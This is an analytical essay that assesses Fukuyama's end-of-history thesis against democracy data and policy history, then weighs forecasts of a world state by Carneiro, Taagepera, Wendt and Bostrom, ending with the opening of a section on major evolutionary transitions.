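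Fukuyama was cautious about particular countries, doubting that Russia and China would become liberal in the foreseeable future and warning that fascism was still possible in the Soviet Union. He thought history could end without every country becoming a successful democracy, as long as countries stopped claiming to represent a higher form of society. He was bolder about war, arguing that territorial conquest had lost all legitimacy since Hitler and that large-scale conflict between major states was disappearing. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 counts against this, although he had allowed that Russia might "remain stuck in history".

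Fukuyama's endpoint is a type of government that many independent states can share, rather than a single power. In *After the "end of history"*, an afterword written for a 2006 edition of the book, he explained that he had meant democracy within nation-states, and that there were practical obstacles to a global democracy that he thought could not be overcome. He also denied that he had argued for American dominance, and said the European Union embodied the end of history better than the United States did.

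### Natural science and the desire for recognition

In the 1989 essay, ideas drive history. Fukuyama rejected the view that free markets inevitably produce free politics, because he thought that economies themselves depend on what people believe. Three years later he gave natural science a much larger part. Fukuyama (1992), introducing *The End of History and the Last Man*, defined history as "a single, coherent, evolutionary process", and the book looks for something that could give this process a direction. Its argument from science has four steps:

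1. Scientific knowledge accumulates, because people do not periodically forget their discoveries.
2. Countries that apply science become richer and win wars, so the others must adopt it or fall behind.
3. Industrial economies need cities, markets and educated workers, so the countries that build them become more alike.
4. Educated people who own property tend to demand a say in government.

Fukuyama knew that the fourth step was weak. His 2006 afterword names China, Singapore and Pinochet's Chile as authoritarian states that modernised successfully. He therefore added a second support, the desire for recognition, meaning the wish to have others acknowledge one's worth. Hegel had imagined two people fighting for prestige until one submits and becomes the other's slave. Neither is satisfied, because the slave gets no recognition and the master gets it only from someone whose opinion he despises.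 Fukuyama argued that only citizens with equal rights can give each other recognition worth having.

Fukuyama argued that science explains why societies change in one direction, and that the desire for recognition explains why they would stop at liberal democracy. But some people want others to recognise them as superior, and equal rights will not satisfy them. Fukuyama discussed this difficulty at length, and worried that comfort and boredom might lead such people to start history again. McCarney, in *Shaping Ends*, finds passages in Fukuyama's book that cannot be reconciled with any end-of-history thesis. One of them seems to be the closing image, in which Fukuyama compares countries to wagons heading for the same town, then admits that nobody can know whether the travellers will like it there or set off on a longer journey.

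### Why science cannot supply an endpoint

Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge does little to weaken the first step of Fukuyama's argument. Fukuyama needed only the broad forecast that knowledge will keep accumulating, and Popper relied on much the same forecast himself. But accumulation gives history a direction without a last stage. If science drives history and never finishes, some later discovery may lead societies beyond liberal democracy.

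The third and fourth steps also depend on what people discover. Nineteenth-century industry needed large numbers of literate workers, who could strike, organise and read newspapers. Rulers with different machines might need fewer such workers, or be able to watch them more closely. In The Independent's *The end of history?* (1999), Fukuyama called the spread of telephones, television and the internet "profoundly democratising" and said that no country could truly cut itself off from the global media.

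*Freedom in the World 2026*, the annual survey of political rights and civil liberties by the American organisation Freedom House, reports that the internet has helped democracy activists over the past twenty years, but that governments have responded with digital surveillance and prosecutions for online speech. China's restrictions on online content have become tighter and more technically sophisticated. Nobody in 1999 could have worked out whether activists or governments would gain more from the internet, because that depended on software nobody had written yet.

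In the same article, Fukuyama conceded the larger point that history will not stop while science keeps advancing, and he said only one of his hundreds of critics had spotted this weakness. He rejected the other critics' objections. In his view, the Asian financial crisis and the stalling of reform in Russia had not produced any workable alternative to liberal democracy and markets.

Fukuyama reasoned that biotechnology might create a new kind of human being, which radicals had tried and failed to do since the French Revolution. He had taken their failure as support for a political order suited to people as they are. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *History Begins Again*, which summarises a longer version of the argument, he saw an early sign of this change in drugs such as Prozac and Ritalin, and thought that scientists might make people less violent within a few generations. A government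 that satisfies human needs today might not satisfy the needs of people altered in this way. If rich parents could buy their children large genetic advantages, for instance, the belief that citizens are equal by nature would be harder to defend.

The biologist E. O. Wilson replied that moral objections would probably confine people to gene therapy and minor enhancement. Events so far favour Wilson, though little time has passed for judging a forecast about generations. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies with edited genes, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Fukuyama (2002) had moved from prediction to prevention in *Our Posthuman Future*, and in a talk on the book he urged people to use technology for therapy and not to redesign the species. *Toward a More Communitarian Future?*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, finds his worry compelling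 but his proposals for governing the technology less persuasive.

The concession turns the thesis into a conditional prediction that liberal democracy is the last stage as long as nobody alters human nature. This still concedes too little, because a discovery can upset the forecast without altering human nature, for example by making it cheaper to censor a billion people. By 2006 Fukuyama was calling his view "only weakly deterministic". He still saw a broad historical trend towards liberal democracy, but thought leadership and individual choice would decide much of what happened.

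### Enlargement, trade with China and Iraq

Senior officials read Fukuyama's *The End of History?* (1989) within weeks of its publication. On 4 September 1989 Charles Powell, Margaret Thatcher's private secretary for foreign affairs, recommended it to her in a memo. Powell summarized the essay as saying that new ideologies were unlikely to emerge, but Fukuyama had said only that he could not rule them out. The memo shows that the thesis reached a head of government, but it is not evidence that Thatcher changed any policy because of it.

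*From Containment to Enlargement* (Lake, 1993), a speech by President Bill Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, gave the administration's first general account of American foreign policy after the Cold War. For decades the United States had tried to contain Soviet communism, and Lake proposed that it should now enlarge the community of market democracies. He rejected Fukuyama's thesis, saying that the world had reached "neither the end of history nor a clash of civilizations" but an opportunity that Americans must not waste. He therefore did not regard the spread of market democracy as inevitable.

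Lake also limited the means, saying that "relatively few" ethnic conflicts would justify American military intervention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military Downplayed in U.S. Role Overseas* (1993). The word "enlargement" never caught on, but The Moscow Times' *The US Role in the New World Order* describes the idea as the basis for NATO's Partnership for Peace, a programme of military cooperation with former communist countries. Lake and Fukuyama both believed that freedom appeals to people everywhere, and American governments had acted on that belief before either of them wrote. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan told the British Parliament that the march of freedom would leave Marxism-Leninism on the "ash-heap of history", and a year later Congress was funding a new body to support democracy abroad.

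On 8 March 2000 Clinton argued for permanent normal trade relations with China, which was about to join the World Trade Organization. He said that China would be importing economic freedom along with American goods, and that people able to realise their dreams would "demand a greater say". He joked that China's attempts to control the internet were like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. But he also said that membership would not create a free society overnight and that China would make its own choice.

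Much of Clinton's case required no theory of history. China would lower its barriers to American exports, while the United States would mostly maintain the access it already gave to Chinese goods. His political argument, that trade would bring reform in China, resembles the third and fourth steps of Fukuyama's argument from science, but Clinton could have found the same idea in decades of earlier work by political scientists on wealth and democracy. It answered critics who wanted to make trade depend on human rights, because if trade would itself bring reform, the United States could wait. The German Social Democrats had also been willing to wait because of a belief about where history was going, though they were waiting for their own victory rather than for a change in another country's government.

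President George W. Bush's administration opened its *National Security Strategy* of September 2002 by saying that the twentieth century had left "a single sustainable model for national success": freedom, democracy and free enterprise. Fukuyama had written something very similar in The Independent, that liberal democracy and a market economy were "the only viable alternatives for modern societies". The administration need not have taken the idea from him, since by then many politicians in both American parties believed it. It also declared that it would attack threats before they had fully formed. This policy was a response to the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, and Fukuyama's thesis does not require it. American forces invaded Iraq in March 2003. The main official reason was the claim, later found to be false, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

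Fukuyama had at first favoured overthrowing Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, as *Francis Fukuyama and History's End* (2026) notes. In January 1998 he signed an open letter asking Clinton to make this the aim of American policy. By 2006 he had broken with the neoconservatives, the writers and officials who had argued hardest for the war. In *After Neoconservatism*, an article for the *New York Times Magazine*, he described his own book as a kind of Marxist argument for slow social evolution towards democracy. Borrowing a description from the political scientist Ken Jowitt, he called the position of the writers William Kristol and Robert Kagan "Leninist", because they believed that power and will could push history along. He also accused supporters of the war of treating democracy as "a kind of default condition" to which a country returns once its dictator is removed.

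The distinction is a good one, because a tendency that works through schooling, incomes and property over several generations gives no reason to think that an army can produce the same result in a year. But Fukuyama signed the 1998 letter, which shows that a person can believe in the gradual tendency and still support using force to get the result quickly. The Nation's *Inside Man*, a review of his 2006 book *America at the Crossroads*, argues that even after the break he remained committed to the unchecked use of American power.

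None of these documents shows an official choosing a policy because of Fukuyama. Powell passed the essay on, Lake disagreed with it, and Clinton and Bush shared an assumption that was older than the essay and had many other sources. The assumption may still have mattered a good deal, because people who expect a country to become democratic anyway will probably take more risks with it, whether by trading with its government or by removing that government.

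### Counting democracies and autocracies

People most often test the forecast with figures from two projects, the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg and Freedom House. V-Dem combines the judgments of thousands of experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses its data to sort countries into four types. A liberal democracy has fair elections, and its courts and legislature restrain the government. An electoral democracy has fair elections but weaker restraints. An electoral autocracy holds elections that are not free and fair. A closed autocracy does not let voters choose the government at all. Freedom House gives each country up to 100 points and places it in one of three groups. The table shows both projects' results for the end of 2025.

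| Source and category | Countries | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem: liberal democracy | 31 | 7% |
| V-Dem: electoral democracy | 56 | 19% |
| V-Dem: electoral autocracy | 57 | 46% |
| V-Dem: closed autocracy | 35 | 28% |
| Freedom House: Free | 88 | 21% |
| Freedom House: Partly Free | 48 | 39% |
| Freedom House: Not Free | 59 | 40% |

V-Dem counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, and about three-quarters of the world's people live in the autocracies. Autocracies may not actually outnumber democracies, because Nord and colleagues put 21 countries so close to the dividing line that there could be anywhere from 74 to 95 democracies and from 84 to 105 autocracies. The population shares are also uncertain, because three of the world's most populous countries, Indonesia, Nigeria and Mexico, are near the line. But most people would live in autocracies even if all three counted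 as democracies.

How well the forecast has done depends on the starting date. The world had 36 democracies in 1975, and the number has more than doubled since. Most of that growth had happened by the early 2000s. The number of democracies peaked at 95 in 2016, and the number of liberal democracies has fallen from 45 in 2009 to 31. In each of the last twenty years, Freedom House has recorded more countries where freedom declined than countries where it improved.

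Measures of democracy that weight countries by population have fallen much further than those that count every country equally. The average country's score on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy is 10 per cent below its 2012 peak. Weighted by population, the average is 30 per cent below its 2003 peak and back to its 1978 level. Freedom House's press release *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that the share of people living in Free countries fell from 46 to 21 per cent in two decades. The number of Free countries barely changed, from 87 to 88.

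India explains most of the difference. Freedom House moved it from Free to Partly Free in 2020, and its 1.4 billion people are nearly 18 per cent of the world's population, so that decision accounts for roughly 18 of the 25 percentage points. Using V-Dem's data, Our World in Data calculates that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India again makes up most of the fall. Anyone who thinks these experts have judged India too harshly will therefore see a much smaller decline.

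Countries between democracy and autocracy are a better test of direction, because Fukuyama's theory predicts that most of them should be moving towards democracy. Of the 59 countries that Freedom House rated Partly Free in 2005, 19 have since become Not Free and only 9 have become Free. Freedom House says this disproves predictions from the early 2000s of worldwide momentum towards liberalisation. Established democracies have done better, since 76 of the 87 countries rated Free in 2005 were still rated Free twenty years later.

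Fukuyama said in 1999 that he had never expected every country to become democratic soon, only the most advanced ones. By that standard, a coup in Mali matters less than events in rich countries. V-Dem's 2026 report counts against his view because the United States has lost its classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than fifty years. Nord and colleagues find that Congress now restrains the president less than at any time in over a century, though they judge that American elections have so far stayed sound. Freedom House still rates the country Free, with 81 points, 12 fewer than in 2005.

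### China's political course

China was the hardest case for the forecast in 1989, and it still is. Fukuyama wrote that more than 20,000 Chinese students, most of them children of the elite, were studying in the West. He found it hard to believe that they would come home to run the country and accept that it remained the only one in Asia untouched by democracy. He predicted "mounting pressure" for political change. The pressure came within months of his February lecture, when students occupied Tiananmen Square. In June the army cleared the streets around it, killing hundreds of people and perhaps many more.

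The 2006 afterword gives a rough figure for testing the economic part of the theory. Fukuyama wrote that once income passes about $6,000 a head, a country is likely to have a middle class, a complex civil society and better education, which promote demand for democracy. China's income per head passed $6,000 in about 2012, the year Xi Jinping became leader of the Communist Party, and has since more than doubled. According to Freedom House, Xi has concentrated authority to an unprecedented degree, and China's score for media freedom fell to 0 out of 4 in 2018. The legislature abolished the presidency's two-term limit the same year. Freedom House gives China an overall score of 9 out of 100, and Nord and colleagues class the country as a closed autocracy.

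People may demand change without achieving it. Freedom House's monitoring project counted nearly 1,400 protests and other acts of dissent in China in the third quarter of 2025, 45 per cent more than a year earlier. A supporter of Fukuyama can take this as the pressure for change that he predicted. But a theory that predicts only pressure is little help in predicting what form of government will result, and Clinton's hopes for trade were about the form of government.

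In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) reported that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country with an income above about $6,000 a head in 1985 dollars. They found much less evidence that growing richer causes a dictatorship to become democratic. Wealth might therefore protect existing democracies without creating new ones. China fits that finding well, but Hungary fits it badly, because it was a member of the European Union and well above the income threshold when V-Dem's experts began to class it as an electoral autocracy.

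### Whether events can count against an ideal

Fukuyama's main defence is that his thesis concerns ideals, so a count of governments cannot refute it. This defence has some merit. If half the world's countries brought back slavery, that would not show that slavery was just. In the same way, liberal democracy might be the best form of government even if most people lived under another one.

The 1989 essay, however, makes a forecast about what people will do as well as a moral judgment. Fukuyama wrote that the ideal would govern the material world in the long run, and he used events as evidence. He argued that fascism died as an idea because it failed, and that moral revulsion had not been enough, since plenty of people had supported it while it seemed to be winning. If defeat could discredit fascism, then repeated failures by democracies, or lasting success by a rival, could discredit liberalism.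 A contributor to The National Interest's *Responses to Fukuyama* describes him as holding that the fall of communism confirms the thesis while nothing since 1989 brings it into doubt. It is unfair to count only the evidence that supports a thesis. The Nation's *Getting to Denmark* reports that he later did this again, refusing to accept liberal democracy's recent stumbles as evidence of limited appeal.

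Some of the evidence about autocracies supports Fukuyama. Most modern authoritarian governments hold regular elections, and Freedom House describes how they invite friendly observers to praise these elections. Rulers would hardly go to this trouble if they had a rival principle that people found convincing. The recent rise in closed autocracies is therefore worse for his thesis than the rise in autocracies as a whole. Nord and colleagues count 35 closed autocracies, up from 22 in 2019. But many of the new ones followed military coups, and officers who seize power usually claim to be restoring order rather than offering the world a better system.

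By Fukuyama's own test, history ends when countries stop claiming to represent a higher form of society, so a rival ideology with a large state behind it and willing followers abroad would count heavily against him. China's leaders have moved some way towards making that claim again. In 2013 the Communist Party warned its officials against constitutional democracy and "universal values", and in 2017 Xi told a party congress that China offered "a new option" to other countries that wanted to develop while keeping their independence. Later that year he said that China would not export its model. Many governments have bought Chinese surveillance equipment, but few people outside China campaign for rule by a Communist Party, whereas millions did in the twentieth century.

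In a 2018 interview with the *New Statesman*, Fukuyama said that China would have a real argument if, in another thirty years, its economy was larger than America's, its people were richer and the country was still holding together. This gives his thesis a test in about 2048, which the original essay lacked. If China meets these conditions, liberal democracy will have a serious competitor by Fukuyama's own standard. Failure would eliminate one competitor, but someone could still think of a better system later.

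## Forecasts of a single world authority

Fukuyama expected history to end with many independent states, yet he thought deep attachment to a nation irrational. The political scientist Alexander Wendt asked why history would stop before people had overcome that attachment. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) argued that history will continue until a single authority controls organised violence everywhere. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro had reached a similar conclusion by counting political units, and Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is similar but more cautious. All three arguments start from the observation that, over several thousand years, people have come to live in fewer and larger political units.

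### Carneiro's count of political units

In a 1978 work that Wendt cites, Carneiro estimated that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. It has about 200 today. In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, Carneiro instead gave a peak of about half a million around 1500 BC and a count of 193 in 2005. He called the trend "irresistible" and thought it would clearly end in the political unification of the world, but he said a world state would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands", if it happened at all.

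Carneiro argued that political units merge when the losers of wars cannot move away. He had lived among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, whose independent village held about 145 people. Their farming produced more per unit of land than that of the Inca, who ruled an empire of some ten million, so good harvests alone could not explain why states form. Villages fought each other in both regions, but in the Amazon forest a defeated village could move and plant new fields. On the coast of Peru, farmland lay in narrow valleys between desert, mountains and sea, so the losers had nowhere to go and submitted to the winners. Groups of villages under one chief then conquered weaker groups, until a single ruler controlled a whole valley.

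Carneiro checked this theory against the Nile, Mesopotamia, the Indus and the Valley of Mexico. The Maya and the Olmec did not fit, because no desert or mountain range enclosed them, so he added that crowded neighbours can also block escape. Popper could have accepted all of this, because the theory states its conditions and historians can test it on many cases.

For the forecast of a world state to be right, the conditions must also hold in future. The losers of a war would still have nowhere to flee, as in the valleys of Peru. But a country that attacks a nuclear power risks annihilation, which the winners in Peru did not. Carneiro himself said of the Iraq war that it is one thing to overwhelm a country and quite another to pacify it. He also said that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. If both remarks are right, it is hard to see how the last few great powers would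 merge.

His own figures show the risk of extending a trend. Before 1500 BC the number of independent units was rising, because villages grew and split. An observer in 1600 BC who extended that trend would have wrongly forecast ever more independent villages.

### How the date depends on the curve

The simplest way to date a world state is to assume that the number of units falls by the same percentage every year. Between 1000 BC and AD 2000 it fell from 600,000 to 200, which means that it halved about every 260 years. Going from 200 to one takes between seven and eight more halvings, or about 1,985 years. In general,

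years remaining = years elapsed × ln(units now) ÷ ln(units then ÷ units now).

The table applies this formula to several starting points and adds one case in which the world loses the same *number* of units each year.

| Start | End | Yearly change | One state in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 in 1000 BC | 200 in AD 2000 | Same number | AD 2001 |
| 600,000 in 1000 BC | 200 in AD 2000 | Same percentage | about AD 3985 |
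| 500,000 in 1500 BC | 193 in AD 2005 | Same percentage | about AD 4350 |
| 50,000 in 3000 BC | 200 in AD 2000 | Same percentage | about AD 6800 |
| 51 in AD 1945 | 193 today | Same percentage | never |

The first row is absurd, but the two counts alone do not rule it out, so preferring one curve to another requires some further reason. The fourth row uses a much lower starting figure, in line with *More People and Yet Fewer States* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024), which puts the number of tribes and states 5,000 years ago in the tens of thousands. Nobody counted villages in the Bronze Age, and uncertainty about the starting figure alone moves the date by more than two thousand years. The last row counts members of the United Nations.

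Researchers have used better measures than a plain count. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, measured areas in historical atlases and calculated an "effective number" of states,

*N* = 1 ÷ (sum of the squares of the states' shares).

Four equal states give an *N* of 4. If one of them breaks into a hundred equal pieces, the plain count rises to 103 but *N* rises only to about 5.3, so missing information about tiny states has little effect on *N*. Over 5,000 years, *N* fell from almost a million to 24 by area, and from about a thousand to 15 by population. Taagepera fitted both declines with curves that fall by a constant percentage each year. The curves must reach 1 at the same time, because a state that holds all the land also holds all the people, and they do so around the year 4000.

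The forecast depends heavily on the requirement that the curves meet. Taagepera reasoned that the number of states by population should be roughly the square root of the number by area, which fits the figures for 3000 BC. For the present it gives about 5, but the actual figure is 15. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) later reported separate dates for the two measures, 1,300 years apart, in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*. In the same book, *How Top States Have Become Larger* projects the growth of the leading state instead.

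In *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data: An Exercise in Archaeomancy*, Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004) used codings of political integration for 289 archaeological traditions covering 12,000 years. They found that the rise in integration fitted a quadratic curve, whose slope changes at a steady rate. They thought it reasonable to extend the curve into the future, though they acknowledged possible problems with the method.

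| Source | What it measures | One state by about |
|---|---|---|
| Taagepera | Effective number, area and population together | 4000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Effective number by area | 3700 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Effective number by population | 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Area of the largest state | 4400 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Population share of the most populous state | 5300 |
| Peregrine and colleagues | Political integration | 5000 |

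A different curve can remove the date altogether. In *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978), Taagepera fitted the size of the largest empires with a logistic curve, which flattens as it nears a ceiling, in this case the world's dry land. The curve rose so slowly near the ceiling that he expected no stable, almost worldwide empire within a thousand years. The logistic and constant-percentage curves can both describe the past tolerably well, and they differ mostly near the ceiling, where there are no data.

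Taagepera and Nemčok insist that "projections are not predictions" and consider a single world state highly unlikely much before the year 3000. A book note published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, gives their combined projected date as 4616 and repeats their comparison to a rabbit's expected lifespan, which means little once the rabbit meets a fox.

Large states have also grown in jumps. Taagepera found sudden increases in their size around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600, and he and Nemčok link these jumps to the speed at which rulers could send messages. Light cavalry helped to create larger empires in the Middle East around 600 BC and reached China about 400 years later. A Chinese forecaster in 500 BC could perhaps have learned of cavalry from abroad, but nobody then could have foreseen the telegraph. Popper's argument that we cannot predict the growth of knowledge therefore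 applies to forecasts of both when and whether states will grow, since a future invention might favour small states.

### The rise in the number of states since 1945

The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today. Some of the countries that joined later were already independent in 1945, but most were former colonies or came from the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia.

*Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, a paper on the size of cities and empires, argues that decolonisation has somewhat masked the long trend. It points to the succession of leading powers, the Dutch, the British and the Americans, each larger than the last. Each did have a larger home territory, but leading other countries is different from governing them, and the British governed far more of the world than the Americans do.

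The reversal also appears in the size of the largest states. According to Taagepera, the largest states after 1600 covered 15 and even 25 per cent of the world's dry land outside Antarctica. Russia, the largest today, covers about 13 per cent, a share that empires had already exceeded before 1600. This reversal may not last, since it spans only one century out of five millennia and earlier reversals were temporary. But a world state would have to endure as well as form, and Taagepera found that large states have not become more durable in 5,000 years, typically staying above half their peak size for 130 years.

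Graber (2015), in *Is Political Evolution Over?*, noticed that the average population of nations grew only modestly in the twentieth century, although on Carneiro's theory the century's large wars and crowded planet should have produced much bigger states. Graber suggests that growth may resume later by force, or that it may have continued in a new form, as nations voluntarily gave up some autonomy to the League of Nations and then the United Nations. The second explanation contradicts Carneiro's view that societies never give up autonomy voluntarily. Graber supports it with a strong correlation between federation and population density, but the analysis has only eleven data points, one for each decade. Two quantities that drift steadily for a century will also usually be correlated, even if neither affects the other.

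### Wendt's five stages

Wendt wanted to show more than a trend towards a world state, which he defined as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, following the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state. It would not need a single army, leader or culture. He would count a fully integrated European Union that covered the whole world.

Part of Wendt's argument concerns weapons. No higher authority protects states, so they arm themselves, and each must copy its rivals' advances or risk defeat, which makes war more destructive. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that nuclear missiles make a state as easy to kill as an individual, which gives states a reason to organise their security together. Deudney called this outcome only probable, and Wendt agreed that fear could not guarantee it. Nuclear powers can deter each other without merging, as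 they did in the Cold War. States may also distrust each other too much to create an authority that would benefit them all.

To close this gap, Wendt used the desire for recognition, which Fukuyama had also taken from Hegel. Fukuyama thought that people could satisfy it as equal citizens of their own country. Wendt objected that a foreign army may still kill them merely for belonging to that country, so foreigners do not fully recognise them. States want recognition too. When two of them grant it to each other, they start to see themselves as members of one group, and this feeling makes a common authority easier to accept. The process has five stages:

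1. In a system of states, nobody recognises anybody. States conquer each other or fight until they are exhausted and accept each other's existence.
2. In a society of states, governments respect each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. Citizens do not like dying in them and press their leaders to stop.
3. In a world society, states settle disputes peacefully, but nobody has to help the victim of a state that breaks the rules.
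4. Under collective security, all defend each. Any member may still leave and rearm.
5. In a world state, an authority can enforce recognition, so it no longer depends on goodwill.

Wendt guessed that the last stage would arrive "within 100–200(?) years" but added that the argument did not depend on the timing. In a talk at Hiram College, Wendt (2015) still held that a world state is inevitable.

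The step from the fourth stage to the fifth is the hardest, because great powers gain least from it. Wendt expects smaller states and armed groups to acquire ever more destructive weapons, until the great powers find keeping their sovereignty more dangerous than sharing it. This forecast depends on how technology develops. A cheap and reliable defence against missiles would make states hard to destroy again, and better surveillance might keep dangerous weapons away from small groups. The great powers could then stay at the fourth stage, or never reach it.

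Wendt compares the process to a puppy growing into a dog, which happens without the puppy intending it, unless disease or death intervenes. Biologists know this from observing many puppies, but Wendt concedes that nobody has observed a world system reach its final stage. Popper raised the same difficulty with his example of a single caterpillar. Wendt suggests using Carneiro's figures, computer simulations and the histories of existing states instead, but says none of them would be decisive. The histories look most useful because there are many of them, although a sample of existing states leaves out unions that fell apart, such as Austria-Hungary, and regions that nobody managed to unite.

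Wendt also interprets apparent setbacks as consistent with the theory. Wendt treats decolonisation as evidence in its favour, because colonised peoples were struggling for recognition and can join a larger union willingly only after they have won it. This may be true of some countries, but it means that mergers and break-ups both count as progress. Wendt argues that an Axis victory in the Second World War would also have fit the theory, because either the conquered peoples would have revolted and restored separate states, or the victors would eventually have recognised them as equals and so created a world state.

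A world state might also form and dissolve repeatedly. Wendt replies that a state that recognised everyone equally would contain nothing that made its collapse inevitable. He may be right, but the history of large states gives his view little support. Carneiro's chiefdoms, though much smaller, could also break apart. In the sixteenth century, a subordinate chiefdom stopped paying tribute to Coosa, in what is now Georgia, and broke away.

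Of the three forecasts, Wendt's is the most plainly historicist in Popper's sense. Wendt names a final state, claims that every path leads there and treats the timing as a detail. But Wendt also calls the theory a scientific conjecture and identifies a mechanism that researchers can examine. That mechanism could be real even if the outcome is not inevitable.

### Shannon's objection about agency

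Wendt was well known for the phrase "anarchy is what states make of it". As a constructivist, he held that the interests and identities of states depend on shared ideas that people can change. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Vaughn Shannon (2005) accused him of abandoning that position by treating a world state as certain. Shannon argued that, for a constructivist, a world state is possible but not inevitable, and that claiming history has a set goal denies human agency in theory and undermines it in practice.

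Wendt had anticipated part of this in 2003, when he argued that states can take many routes to the end, and that people's choices determine which one they take and how much suffering it involves. He also recognised that belief in the outcome might encourage governments to cooperate sooner, but could do harm if others used it to justify forcing history along, as he thought the Nazis and Bolsheviks had done. In the exchange between Shannon and Wendt (2005), he added that thinking about an end-state makes people aware of how their everyday actions contribute to it, and gives them hope that they can decide their fate collectively.

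This answers the practical half of Shannon's objection better than the theoretical half. Wendt's talk of struggle and choice suggests that, in Cohen's terms, a world state would come about through what people do, so they would keep their agency. But he also writes that a world state will emerge whether or not anyone intends it, and that setbacks never last. If governments can choose at every stage, they can keep choosing to retain their sovereignty. Wendt needs a reason why they would not do so for ever. His reasons why they might find it disadvantageous make that choice less likely, but still possible.

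### Bostrom's reasons for expecting a singleton

Bostrom calls the singleton hypothesis "more likely true than not". His first reason is a trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and then to multinational organisations, regional alliances and international governance. He cites Robert Wright's *Nonzero* for this trend.

Wright's book explains the trend by gains from cooperation. Suppose two villages would each gain from an irrigation canal that neither can dig alone. To build it together, they need someone to organise the work and stop either side from cheating. New technology keeps creating opportunities like this, often over longer distances, and larger organisations form to exploit them. This explanation meets Popper's demand that a forecaster say what sustains a trend. It does not show that the trend will end in a single authority, because separate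 states can also dig canals, trade and sign treaties together.

The last steps in Bostrom's sequence also differ from the earlier ones. City-states lost their armies and their final say over taxes when they became part of a nation state, but members of the United Nations have kept both. By Bostrom's definition of a singleton, the trend has therefore not moved beyond the nation state.

Bostrom also gives reasons besides the trend for expecting a singleton. People may come to support one because it could prevent arms races or a wasteful race to colonise space. A war fought with weapons of mass destruction could hasten this, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. One group could also gain a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or nanotechnology and prevent others from catching up. Alternatively, advanced cultures might all come to share the same basic values.

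Having several routes can push a probability above one half without any law of history. If there are four routes, each with a 20 per cent chance and independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁴ = 59 per cent.

But the routes are probably not independent. If the same conditions would make all four succeed or all four fail, the chance is still only 20 per cent.

Some technologies could affect several routes to a singleton. Bostrom lists surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, better communications and artificial intelligence as developments that might help one to form. He lists cryptography as a possible obstacle, because it may make it harder for a central authority to control people as more of life and business moves online. It would be less of an obstacle to a singleton based on shared values. No one can tell by extending a trend whether surveillance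 or cryptography will prevail, because that depends on techniques that people have yet to invent.

Bostrom's hypothesis is only weakly historicist. Its appeal to a trend from bands to global bodies is open to Popper's criticism, but the rest consists of possible causes and an estimate of how likely a singleton is. Bostrom also allows that if a singleton would do more harm than good, people may see this and successfully resist it, whereas in Wendt's theory such resistance cannot succeed permanently.

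### Forecasts without a date

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is hard to test because it says "eventually" and gives no date, and other forecasts have the same weakness. *Upward Sweeps in The Historical Evolution* (2005), a paper on the growth of cities and states, predicts that expanding states "will probably eventually" produce a single world state, so there is no year by which the forecast will have failed. Taagepera and Nemčok's forecast is easier to test. They called a world state highly unlikely much before 3000, so one that formed in 2200 would count heavily against them.

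An undated probability can nevertheless be reasonable. Suppose that in any century there is a chance *a* that a permanent world authority forms, and a chance *b* that something rules it out for good, such as human extinction. The chance that the authority comes first is

*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

If *a* is 2 per cent and *b* is 1 per cent, the answer is two-thirds. Halving both doubles the average time everything takes but leaves the answer at two-thirds. Someone may therefore have grounds for a view about the outcome but not about its date.

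By the same calculation, if *a* and *b* stay constant, the chance of ever having a world authority is still two in three after a thousand years in which neither event has happened. Such a long wait is only weak evidence that *a* is smaller than expected. If *b* is 1 per cent, the chance of ever having a world authority is two in three when *a* is 2 per cent and one in six when *a* is 0.2 per cent. Yet ten centuries with neither event would raise the odds of the lower value by a factor of only 1.2.

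The argument that anything possible must happen given enough time fails if the chance of it happening shrinks fast enough. Suppose the chance that a world state forms is 1 per cent this century and halves every century after that. The chance that one ever forms is then less than 2 per cent. The chance could shrink this way if governments became better at living with each other, or if settlers spread through space faster than any authority could follow.

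Forecasters can make an undated claim easier to test by adding predictions about the nearer future. Wendt could say how many countries he expects to accept binding collective security by 2100, and Bostrom could say how his estimate would change if cryptography stayed ahead of surveillance. Without such additions, the singleton hypothesis would be most clearly refuted if intelligent life from Earth went extinct before any singleton formed, and no one from Earth could observe that result.

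## The argument from major evolutionary transitions

Forecasts of a world state are based on a few thousand years of political history. Some writers extend the trend towards larger units back almost four billion years, to the molecules that joined to form the first cells, and forward to a single organisation that would include every AI system on Earth. They draw on research into *major evolutionary transitions*, changes in which formerly independent living units become parts of a new, larger individual.

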